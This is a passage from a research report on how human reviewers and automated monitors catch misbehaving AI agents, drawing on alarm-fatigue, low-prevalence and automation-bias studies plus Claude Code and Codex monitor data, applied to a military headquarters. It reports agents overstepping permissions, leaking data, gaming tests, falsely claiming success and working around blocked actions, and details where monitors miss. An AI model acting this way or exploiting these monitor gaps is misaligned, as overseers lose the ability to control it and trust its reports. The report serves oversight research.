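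These results do not justify tolerating misses in order to avoid false alarms. Dixon's students corrected 95 percent of their alarm's misses because they expected them and had the gauge in front of them, but a duty officer cannot watch every action that the monitor leaves unflagged. Dixon and colleagues measured the damage to people's performance, and an uncorrected miss in a headquarters could do far more harm than a slow response.

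### Missing what is rare

A person who reviews alarms is also searching for something rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started research on the effect. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, searchers went from missing 7 percent of targets to missing 30 percent.

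Missing a rare target during a search differs from a guard looking away at the wrong moment, because the searcher has time to find the target but stops looking. Older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching baggage look at fewer objects and decide faster that a bag is clear when threats are rare. An officer working through a long list of logged alarms could do the same.

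Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated searchers' sensitivity (how well they tell targets from other items) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). When targets were rare, searchers used a much stricter criterion, by 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

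The true effect may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the studies used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and few went below 1 percent, whereas only 0.09 percent of alarms are true in the worked example. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when prevalence dropped further, but we can't extrapolate that trend to 0.09 percent with much confidence.

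The criterion shifted considerably more in studies where searchers learned after each display whether they had been right. An officer who investigates every alarm and almost always finds it false gets this kind of feedback all day. In other experiments, described by Caruso and colleagues, people sorted items one at a time without learning the right answers, and they widened their idea of a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who never hears how cases turned out might likewise start to treat harmless oddities as misbehaviour. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has mostly just reduced the bias towards reporting nothing.

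### Planting artificial targets

Airports try to counter the problem by making threats seem more common. Software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial. Many countries require such systems, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the images.

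*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of displays with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, and these also caused more false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared a burst of this kind with planted targets scattered through the task, as in airports. The 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. About half the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones, all containing a T. The others saw 50 extra displays in a single block, and half of these contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, by about the same amount,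 and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

In a follow-up with 160 students, the target could be a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent with planted targets. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain why the earlier students improved only on the planted letter. They did not examine more items before giving up.

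This is a serious limit for a monitor of AI agents. Planted queries to the informant database would probably help an officer notice such queries, but might not help the officer notice an agent that quietly drops doubtful reports from its summaries. People also can't plant kinds of misbehaviour they haven't thought of. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that even in airports, where the threats are familiar, artificial images sometimes look unrealistic, which may make them less useful. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

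Planting enough cases is also difficult. Becker's 50 scattered displays raised the share of displays containing a target from 10 to 25 percent. In the worked example, the command would have to plant about 1,100 alarms a day to raise the share of true-looking alarms from 0.09 percent to only 10 percent, which would add 37 hours of review a day. It would also have to keep any halt ordered over a planted alarm from reaching the real agent, which might be hunting for the launcher.

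### Sensible discount or inattention?

An officer who leaves an alarm unanswered may have correctly judged that it wasn't worth checking, or may hardly have noticed it. A count of unanswered alarms doesn't show which happened. A more reliable monitor would be enough to fix the first problem, but an inattentive officer may also need rest, fewer tasks or a different display.

Researchers can distinguish deliberate discounting of alarms from inattention by offering people a check that takes effort. Most of Manzey's students checked unreliable alarms once they could, so the students who had ignored such alarms earlier were probably discounting them deliberately. Researchers can also vary the stakes while keeping the alarm's precision the same. People who are weighing the alarm should respond more often when the penalty for a miss rises, whereas people who have stopped paying attention should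 change little. Manzey and colleagues kept the points the same throughout, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately also helps distinguish reasonable responses from mistakes. When targets are rare, the same evidence is less likely to indicate a real target than when they are common, so a searcher should want more evidence before reporting one. Part of the low-prevalence effect is therefore reasonable. It becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with a bomb, and the searcher's criterion does not allow for that. A fall in sensitivity is harder to justify. Dixon's students with frequent false alarms could have ignored the alarm and read the gauge, which should have made them about as accurate as the students with no alarm. They did worse, so discounting a poor alarm does not fully explain their performance.

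Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to separate targets that students never looked at from targets they looked at but failed to recognise. Without planted targets, students missed about 18 percent of targets because they never looked at them, and planting reduced this to about 12 percent. For a monitor of AI agents, a log of which records the officer opened before dismissing an alarm could help make a similar distinction.

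### Trusting the machine too much

People can also accept a machine's output too readily, an error called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

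People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight distrust among beginners, excessive trust among people who know a little, and better judgement among the experienced. People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who had got them all right.

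Switching is only a rough measure of misplaced trust, because people should switch when good advice corrects a wrong answer. The most experienced people switched even less than the beginners, so the switching rates alone are not enough to conclude that beginners trusted the AI too little and experts trusted it the right amount. The better evidence is that, among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches after AI advice that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent as experience with AI increased. However, there were few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

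Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and AI background. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them.

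Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that military training may not reduce distrust of AI. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials matches the total they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. People who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

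The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which is encouraging, but military training is only one possible cause. The cadets did the task three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The experiment also covered only wrong advice that people could accept or refuse. It did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the danger when a monitor misses a problem.

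Automation bias and the cry-wolf effect can therefore occur in the same headquarters. An officer might dismiss the monitor's alarms out of habit and still accept the agent's target list too easily. Experience with AI may reduce automation bias without reducing the cry-wolf effect, since none of these aircraft experiments exposed people to a long run of false alarms.

### From minutes on a task to months on watch

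Most of these participants were students who worked for about an hour at most, for course credit or a few euros or dollars. Manzey's students knew their alarm's precision before they started, and Dixon's had a real failure on every second trial. A duty officer may go for weeks without a true alarm and has no reliable figure for precision. None of the experiments tested military staff receiving alarms about an AI agent. A study of 1,053 testers who reviewed an agent's work comes closer.

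The students could not silence the alarm, ask for a higher threshold or learn from a colleague which warnings people usually ignore, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Longer exposure could also make people respond worse to unreliable alarms. Fatigue over a night shift or a deployment of several months may matter more than anything that changed between two 13-minute blocks. Records from hospitals and air traffic control cover such periods but lack a laboratory's controlled comparisons.

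Longer exposure could also help. Manzey and colleagues presented true and false alarms in random order, so students who could not check the alarms could not learn to tell them apart. On a real watch, false alarms often have recurring causes. After a month, the duty officer might know that one kind of query always triggers the monitor when the commander gives orders by voice, and could dismiss those alarms quickly and correctly. But the officer could also dismiss the informant query just as quickly on the day the commander had not approved it.

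## How well monitors and human reviewers catch misbehaving AI agents

Most of the field evidence on this question comes from programming, because coding agents ask for permission so often. These agents run commands on the user's computer, and until recently they usually asked the user before each risky one. The companies that sell them have records of how users answer, and have begun to let automatic monitors make these decisions instead. The monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code was an optional feature in March 2026. By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

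### How Claude Code's monitor checks an action

Claude Code first sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so the agent may do both freely. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can undo an edit. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including system commands, web requests and any work the agent hands to other agents.

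The classifier then works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no on whether to block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, as it does for a minority of actions, the model reads the same material again in a slower second stage, with instructions to reason before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.

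Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from staff use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of excess initiative | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms by about 95 percent, from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but misses more than doubled. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, the command in the worked example would get about 480 false alarms for each true alarm.

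The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The monitor missed about nine of 52 cases (17 percent), and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. For example, the classifier might treat the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Changing the classifier's input did not solve the problem either. It did worse on cases of excess initiative when it was also given the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Given only the agent's commands,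 it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

When one agent delegates a task to another, it is also easy to lose track of what the user authorised. The second agent's monitor treats the task as the user's own instruction, so everything in it appears authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back. A military network of agents would need similar checks, since a request for informants' names could pass through several agents before one of them opened the database.

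### What a blocked action costs

If false alarms occur at random at a rate of 0.4 percent, a task with 100 checked actions has a 33 percent chance of at least one. A monitor that ended the task at each alarm would wrongly end a third of such tasks. Claude Code refuses only the flagged action, so after a false alarm the agent usually just has to retry, and nobody has to review the alarm.

Claude Code turns to the user after twenty blocks, or after three in a row. Random false alarms would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach twenty blocks. Three in a row could come much sooner, because an agent that really needs a certain permission will probably be blocked for the same reason each time it tries. Those are often the cases a person should see, but Claude Code then goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand, which the monitor was meant to replace.

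OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where an agent can do only limited harm, and the agent requested permission to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewing model approved 713 requests and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

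These figures show a large drop in interruptions, but not how many of the seven refusals were justified. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of cases of excess initiative, though OpenAI invented those cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. To measure needless refusals, the company tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. This is good evidence that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would allow, but weaker evidence that its decisions are right, since users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

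### One dangerous command among many requests

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how carefully people read an AI agent's requests for approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a prepared environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

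Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The monitor's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers would also have added little to the monitor, according to the published counts. They refused only 6 commands that the monitor allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and the monitor to recognise, which is another example of shared errors.

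The 13.6 percent figure should be treated with caution. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product and published it when it announced that the monitor would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, or how many the monitor would have blocked in the same sessions. A monitor that blocked more requests of every kind, harmful or harmless, would have scored better on this test. The fall from 17 to 5 percent could partly be because hasty testers get through more requests and so were more likely to reach 50.

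Still, the result fits the laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that people who must keep clicking to approve will clearly not behave safely. He also noted that the monitor let 11 percent of the commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to resist planted instructions.

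If reviewers' attention declines as the testers' did, asking them about more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewer fatigue, without testing any people. The testers' figures give a rough idea of the effect's size. Suppose an agent asks about 200 actions, one of which is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. On average, the reviewer then has an 8 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter instead passes on only the 40 most suspicious actions, and these include the dangerous one 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 15 percent, which is still poor.

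Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment, which found no benefit from asking them less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 60 percent of these seven. For another group, a model automatically approved eight of the safe actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 54 percent of the seven.

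Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher scores. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. Participants who reviewed every action spent about two and a half minutes deciding, so they hardly had time to tire. The actions were also milder, and people's answers varied with the stakes. Among those who reviewed every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

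A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for whether the assistant should always take, ask about or never take each of four kinds of action. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went too far, compared with 40 percent in the group that had to approve each action by hand, even though they had fewer requests to read. The comparison is imperfect, because people in this group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group. But it suggests that reducing the number of requests will not by itself make people answer them well. The group's preference for being asked also suggests that a commander who writes rules for an agent may leave most of the decisions to the duty officer.

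### What a 97 percent approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through without reading. But if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. Automated reviewers also have high approval rates, though they can't get tired. Anthropic's monitor let through 99.6 percent of ordinary actions, and OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99 percent of what reaches it. An approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right requests.

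Anthropic contrasts the 97 percent approval rate with the response to plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, 39 percent of which users reject. Users are therefore willing to say no, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and it is easy to change because the work has not begun. The gap between 3 and 39 percent is therefore a poor measure of lost attention, though it does suggest that a person's judgement is more useful on a plan than on the hundredth command.

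Many Claude Code users avoid being asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests bypassed, and 62 percent of users have at some point either bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands. About half of those who use the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything run. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users let the agent run any command beginning with "python". Nobody reviews the commands that these settings let through. Some users may have good reason to allow this, for example if the agent is working on a disposable copy.

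Reviewers sometimes approve harmful actions because the request does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script contains. Even a rested, careful reviewer would have approved many of these requests, so displaying the command's effects more clearly might have helped more than giving the reviewer a break.

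Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. Unlike the tester study, this comparison has the advantage of covering people's own work. But users chose their mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Another limitation is that a model judged the harm. The difference supports the claim that the monitor is at least as safe as ordinary use of manual approval, but doesn't show how much safer it is.

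### The same test cases for 22 monitors

Both companies tested their own monitors, mostly on their own data. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models on the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench, the set of matched pairs mentioned earlier. For each case, the model read a request and a response and judged whether the response contained misbehaviour.

The cases cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Of these, 1,172 concern whether the response broke a safety rule or a limit on permissions, for example by writing insecure code. Another 962 test whether a misleading hint made a model abandon a correct answer. The researchers kept only cases where the model had answered correctly without the hint, to be sure that the hint was the cause. The last 876 concern specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, such as writing a program that passes its tests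 without doing the work. Two experts had to agree on each example of gaming.

Miss rates ranged from below 10 percent to about 70 percent. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54, although a few did fairly well on both. The researchers also tried requiring the monitor to quote evidence for its accusations. They report detailed results for four models:

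| Model | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Requiring monitors to quote evidence made three of the four models more likely to flag misbehavior, perhaps because a model that must look for something to quote usually finds something. An officer should therefore not assume that an alarm with a supporting quotation is more likely to be true.

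Training a monitor on known misbehaviour helped it catch only similar cases. After training on examples of insecure code, a small model went from missing 59 percent of such cases to missing none, with only 3 percent false alarms. But it then missed 86 percent of the cases of gaming in code. Similarly, students who practised searching for one planted letter were no better at finding another. A military monitor trained on last year's incidents could do very well in tests but be worse than an untrained one at detecting new kinds of misbehaviour.

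The benchmark produced false-alarm rates of 30 to 60 percent, compared with Anthropic's 0.4 percent, but its material was much harder. Each harmless response in the benchmark answers the same request as a bad one, while most of what a coding agent does is plainly harmless. The models were also fairly cheap, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Claude Code's monitor did worse on harder material too. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81 percent and a false-alarm rate of 19.8 percent. They attribute these rates to the workload and do not see them as contradicting Anthropic's figures. A supplier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on a new kind of work, and somebody has to measure it on that work to find out.

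### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent can also fail by reporting that it has finished a task when it has not. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which examines 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. Of the 1,730 failed tasks, 616 ended in a false claim of success. An airline agent, for example, might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows none. The military equivalent would be an agent that tells the duty officer it has checked every sighting of the launcher when it has skipped some.

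Advani trained a simple detector that looks for telltale word patterns, then asked what it would find if people could review only a fixed share of the tasks, starting with the most suspicious.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Share of false successes found | Share of flags that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Doubling the review effort from 10 to 20 percent finds another 17 percent of the false successes, but more than two-thirds of all the flags are then false. Reporting a monitor's results by review effort is useful for a team with limited time. But precision also depends on the base rate, and about 7 percent of the tasks in this test were false successes. If only 1 in 1,000 tasks were a false success and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 percent of the flags at the middle setting would be true.

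The paper also compares the detector with language models acting as judges. It reports that the best judge found only 13 percent of the false successes at a 10 percent review rate, against the detector's 72 percent. The comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes made up about 45 percent of the tasks in its test and only about 7 percent in the detector's. These base rates come from multiplying the share of tasks reviewed by the precision, then dividing by the share of false successes found. When 45 percent of tasks are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of tasks can find only 22 percent of them.

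The detector still seems better than the judges. Given one false success and one real one, it ranks the false one as more suspicious about 83 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best judge and 50 percent for guessing. Advani traces the judges' trouble to the agents' confident closing messages, which the judges took as evidence that the work was done. A busy officer could easily make the same mistake with a well-written summary.

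The detector performs worse on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 67 percent. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field to recover most of the loss, and a command starting a new type of mission may have none. Comparing the agent's claim with the records avoids this problem. In the one set of tasks where a simulated customer could check the results independently, 3 percent of failures were false successes, compared with 45 and 48 percent in the other two. Advani warns that the three sets also differed in other ways.

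### Alarms that arrive after the action

Many organisations build agents on models they rent, so the supplier may run the monitor. OpenAI's monitoring service for customers looks for agents that misread their instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. A flag does not confirm that an agent misread its instructions, and it may arrive after the agent has acted.

Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Some connections allow only alerts, and this monitoring system does not cover one widely used interface. The alert contains an identification number that the customer's software must use to fetch the details, which may not include a reason for the alarm. A record showing that OpenAI paused the request confirms that OpenAI registered a block, but not that the agent stopped.

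OpenAI tells customers who receive a stop to send the agent no further actions, keep the records and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The advice is sound, but following it takes much longer than two minutes, and the duty officer would first have to find out which agent the number referred to.

A false alarm here is also more disruptive than one in Claude Code, because the customer cannot resume the stopped conversation. OpenAI's guide gives no false-alarm rate or miss rate, so a customer cannot tell whether the stops do more good than harm without keeping their own count.

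### From programming to a headquarters

The finding most likely to hold in military work is that people who approve long runs of mostly harmless requests overlook the rare bad one. Anthropic's tests and the laboratory experiments both found this effect, and it doesn't depend on the requests involving computer code. The size of the effect could differ for military officers, so the 13.6 percent rate is not a sound basis for planning. Officers are accountable for what they approve and have more at stake than hired testers, which could make them more careful, but a long night watch could make them worse.

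The monitors' error rates should carry over less well. Claude Code's monitor can read the user's written instructions, yet most of its mistakes are about what those instructions permit. A headquarters also relies on spoken orders, standing instructions and rules about who may see what. A monitor without access to these will probably have a false alarm rate above 0.4 percent, and giving it access would mean recording orders that officers now give by voice.

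Refusing one action and letting the agent try another way can save time in military staff work, but it can also leave out a check the commander wanted. If the monitor had blocked the informant query automatically, the agent might have used a reliability score for the source instead of the name, and the officer would have lost no time. But if the commander had approved the query aloud, the agent would have drafted the target list without that check, and the list might have looked just as convincing. The commander might discover the bad workaround only after a strike, whereas a programmer often discovers one when the software fails its tests. A military version should therefore record on the finished product which checks the monitor refused.

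Claude Code can also leave many actions unchecked because programmers can reverse them. A headquarters could treat drafts and private notes the same way, but not messages to other units or commands to drones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends matching permissions to the risk of each action, making mistakes recoverable, and agreeing on the goal and scope before the agent starts. The last would help the duty officer, because the commander could decide in advance, without a two-minute deadline, whether the agent may consult informants' names.

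Alert thresholds set for commercial products need more caution in military use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI set up its automatic code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it misses more bugs as a result, because people bypass a noisy tool. They count the time spent checking each finding as a drawback, along with the harm of a false alarm. The argument has some force for military monitors, since soldiers may bypass noisy tools too. But the balance suits a product whose misses mostly leave bugs that somebody can fix later. An armed force that buys the same monitor gets the same balance unless it can change the threshold.

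Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and said in March that its monitor was no substitute for careful human review of such changes. The company's tester study suggests that careful review may be uncommon. A command could use the study's method to test its own officers. It would occasionally replace the text of a real request with a dangerous one, keep the officer's answer from reaching the agent, and then show the officer the original request. One substitution per officer each week would add little work, and after a few months the command would know roughly what share of dangerous requests its officers catch.

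## Alarm records from hospitals, security centres and air traffic control

AI coding agents have been asking people for permission for only a few years. Hospitals, computer-security teams and air traffic controllers have dealt with unreliable alarms for much longer, and some have kept good records, though these don't come from controlled experiments.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013 for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

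Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false. A single patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the sensors, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80 percent of everyone else's. The share of false alarms varied a lot by rhythm. It was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat.

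Many of the true alarms were useless too. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Hospital researchers therefore often count actionable alarms, which are those that require someone to act. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the actionable share ranged from under 1 percent to 36 percent across hospital settings. A monitor of AI agents could have the same problem if it correctly reports many small, harmless breaches.

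Some of the alarms in San Francisco resulted from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set one heart rhythm alarm to appear as silent text, but the hospital had given it a sound. It went off 4,361 times and was false 95 percent of the time, and the rhythm needed no treatment even when the alarm was true. One patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate stayed just above the limit of 130 and nobody raised it.

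In other cases, the monitor had collected evidence against an alarm but did not display it. When a patient brushes their teeth, six of the seven heart signals that the monitor collects can look like a lethal rhythm, while the seventh may look normal. The bedside screen showed only two signals, so nurses had to print them out to see all seven.

Drew and colleagues judged only the alarms, so their census cannot show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

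### Do nurses answer more slowly after many needless alarms?

In 2010 a patient at an American hospital died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate that none of the staff on duty remembered hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. For years hospitals had little better evidence than individual cases like this one, which cannot show how common alarm fatigue is.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded in a room with no clinician in it, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared that time with the number of needless alarms from the same child's monitor in the previous two hours.

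| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, minutes to respond (model estimate) | Ward, minutes to respond (model estimate) | Ward, minutes until half the alarms had a response | Ward, minutes until three-quarters had a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

Modelled response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the raw ward data, however, nurses who had had 80 or more needless alarms answered half of the next ones about as fast as before, but took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them. This last group contains only 58 alarms, probably from very few children, so the result could reflect unusual conditions on a single afternoon.

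The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but workload could explain it too, because a very sick child both sets off more alarms and makes more work for the nurse. Slow responses could also cause needless alarms. If a nurse is busy with another patient, nobody fixes a loose sensor, so needless alarms pile up and the next response is late as well. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reported that 60 percent of alarms in a different set of intensive-care units came in the morning shift, when doctors also do their rounds and relatives visit.

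Another study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, points towards workload as the reason for slow responses. According to a summary by Paine and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to reach the others. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference, although false alarms are the ones that should make people distrust alarms.

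Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the median response took 10.4 minutes. Nurses reached those 50 in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). If that figure is right, the nurses were somehow telling urgent alarms from the rest, and their slowness was largely good judgement. In the 2015 study, however, an alarm counted as actionable mainly if it led to treatment or a consultation. If the later study used the same definition, some alarms may have counted as non-actionable only because the child had recovered before the nurse arrived.

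Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses also responded faster when they had only one patient, early in a shift, and when a patient had needed treatment after an earlier alarm. The first two findings suggest that workload and tiredness slow responses, and the third suggests that nurses learn from how often alarms turn out to matter. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster. More experienced nurses may have learned which alarms can wait, or years of noise may have made them less responsive to alarms.

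Separating these explanations requires changing the number of alarms without changing the workload. A command could do this more easily than a hospital. It could choose at random which watches use a lower threshold, then compare how officers on the two kinds of watch respond to planted dangerous requests.

### Overridden drug warnings

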